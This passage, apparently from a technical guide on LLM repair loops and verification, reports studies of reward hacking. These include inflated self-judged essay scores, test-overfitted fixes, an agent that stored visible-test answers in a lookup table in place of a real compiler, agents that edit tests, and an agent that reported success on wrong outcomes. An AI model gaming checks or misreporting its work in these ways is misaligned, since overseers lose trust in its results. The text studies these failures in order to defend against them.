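| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 77% |
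| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 67% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 94% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 91% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests only as feedback | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 97% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 95% |

Three repairs are a reasonable default for four of these systems, but the plain chat loop and INTERVENOR still had a quarter to a third of their gains to come after the third repair. After four repairs, every system had achieved at least about 80% of the gain it achieved after ten. Kiecker and colleagues found that the shape of the curve depended more on the system than on the model. This suggests measuring the curve once for each pipeline, although a change of model is still a good reason to check it again.

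The size of the first gain can be misleading, as the two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show. The version that received the tests in its first prompt gained only 4.6% from the first repair because it had already used them in its first attempt. The other version received the tests only after its first attempt failed. As with the unclear instruction in Self-Refine, giving the executor the requirements at the start can make much of the repair unnecessary.

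*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) found that GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved even faster at the start. The models had ten attempts to repair each faulty program, and the first attempt produced 53% of the total improvement in tests passed. Among the programs that never recovered, 38% stayed exactly the same for all ten attempts when the model saw only the latest criticism, and 49% did when it also saw the full history. Stopping at the first few repeats would have saved most of the calls spent on these unchanged programs.

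The same experiment suggests a way to predict whether repair will work. The models wrote five programs for each task before any repair. If at least one of the five passed, a failed program for that task was 36 times as likely to be repaired successfully as one from a task where all five failed. When the tests are trustworthy, a program that passes makes repairing the others pointless, so the signal is more useful when several fresh attempts all fail. More repairs will probably fail too, and the system should re-examine the plan or the check.

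More reasoning per round doesn't replace better information. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), models reviewed and repaired programs under their own guidance for up to five passes and solved most of the recoverable problems within the first two. After that, models such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 kept making similar edits to the same lines. More reasoning didn't increase the share of correct repairs, and it lowered that share for most models.

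These limits come mainly from programming tasks, and the right limit depends on the task. DS-STAR kept improving up to 20 rounds because many of its rounds added new steps to a plan. A small default limit should therefore allow another round when the last one brought measurable progress.

### Outputs that satisfy the verifier but not the task

Some errors remain after any number of rounds because the verifier doesn't detect them. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o mini generated graphs to match written requirements, with the maximum number of rounds set as high as 20. Most of the gains came within about five rounds. The score on requirements about the graph's meaning stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 at every limit because the verifier had already accepted the graphs.

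A loop can also make this problem worse through reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that this can happen without any training. One copy of a model edited college application essays, and another scored them from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The loop ran for five rounds on 23 essays, and people with a background in the humanities scored every version separately.

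GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The model and human scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human raters saw little improvement after the first round. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores for its later essays were still rising.

Pan and colleagues traced much of the problem to shared context. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when the editor and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones. These models are old, but a current pipeline can easily apply the same remedy by having the verifier judge each version in a fresh context that contains the criteria and the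 sources but not the planner's explanation of its changes.

Measurements on coding agents show the same effect when tests replace the judge. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied 449 real bug reports and feature requests. A model wrote a fix and a test, and a loop revised either one for up to 15 rounds until the fix passed. The researchers then ran hidden tests from the original projects.

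With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the generated test on the first attempt, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The repair loop got another 22 fixes to pass the generated test, but 14 of those (63.6%) failed the hidden tests, a much higher share than among the first drafts. Of the eight that passed both, one had already been correct before the repair. The loop also broke two correct fixes, so the net gain was five solved tasks.

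In one case, a web framework displayed stored data in Python's format instead of JSON. The revised fix passed the generated test, which contained one simple example. But nothing in the loop's feedback covered data that couldn't be converted to JSON. For such data, the fix showed an empty value, while the project's own test required the original text.

Hiding the generated test from the model helped only a little. When the model received just a pass or fail signal, 14 fixes passed the test, and eight of those were wrong. Hiding the test reduced false successes, but real ones also fell from eight to six.

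Tests can miss more of the task as programs get larger. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a user would. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

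The most extreme case came from a task to write a compiler. An agent used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

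Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping function couldn't use columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so part of the gap is ordinary failure.

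An earlier experiment by the same team, described in the paper's appendix, measured the effect of more rounds. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers then tested whether this also made training a full model faster. The gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100. Asking agents to review their own work for false improvements whenever the visible score rose reduced the rate of false improvements from 78.5% to 59.1% on this task but increased it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

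*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs a reviewer can look for in the code, such as branches that depend on the names of test files or on expected outputs. It also warns of agents that change the tests. In a report pipeline, the equivalents would be a section that repeats the wording of a criterion without answering the question, or a planner that edits the criterion.

### Adding a final check from outside the loop

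A held-out check runs only once, after the last revision, so the planner and the executors cannot adjust their work to it. For the building-cost report, a check inside the loop might compare the listed figures with the source document. A held-out check could recalculate the cost per square metre, or give a fresh model only the user's request and the finished report and ask whether the report answers the request.

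Final checks are particularly useful when an agent's report of success is unreliable. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks in business software. Faulty code produced error messages, but poor business decisions usually didn't. In one case, the agent assumed without evidence that damaged LED boards belonged in a fridge. Because the agent almost always reported success, only the task's separate verifier revealed when the outcome was wrong.

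If an output fails a held-out check and the system sends the details back for another attempt, the check is no longer held out, and passing it next time is weaker evidence that the output is correct. The system can still return the details for one more repair if it has another unused check for the new version. Otherwise, it can deliver an earlier version that passes or hand the problem to a person.

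Moving more checks into the loop can help or hurt. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to nine on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands in closely connected code. Checks for known requirements belong in the loop, since an executor can't meet a requirement it hasn't received. The held-out set should test the same requirements in new combinations or on new examples.

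Held-out checks can also miss errors. If the same planner writes both sets of checks, it may leave the same requirement out of each. A small set is likely to miss rare errors. Suppose a report contains 200 factual claims and a verifier checks a random 30. The sample will almost certainly include a wrong claim if there are 20 of them, but if there is only one, the sample will miss it 85% of the time. It makes more sense to check every figure that other sections depend on.

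Human review can catch a requirement that nobody turned into a check, but people can't read everything that agents produce. Supervision during the work can also miss problems. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed an established collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that declared the same variable twice. The established collection contained only valid programs, so neither the agent nor its supervisor had any sign of the problem.

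That 14.5-point gap was still much smaller than the median of 55 points for unsupervised agents on the same task. But the supervised compiler also had far more tests and was much larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much the supervision contributed.

Since a reviewer's time is limited, the system should direct the reviewer to where the checks are weakest, such as passages on which the verifiers' votes were split, conclusions that no program can test, and text that changed in the last round. In the building-cost report, a program can confirm that the figure of 48 million appears in all five sections. A person should read section 8's argument about whether the building is within its budget, alongside the user's request and the cost table.
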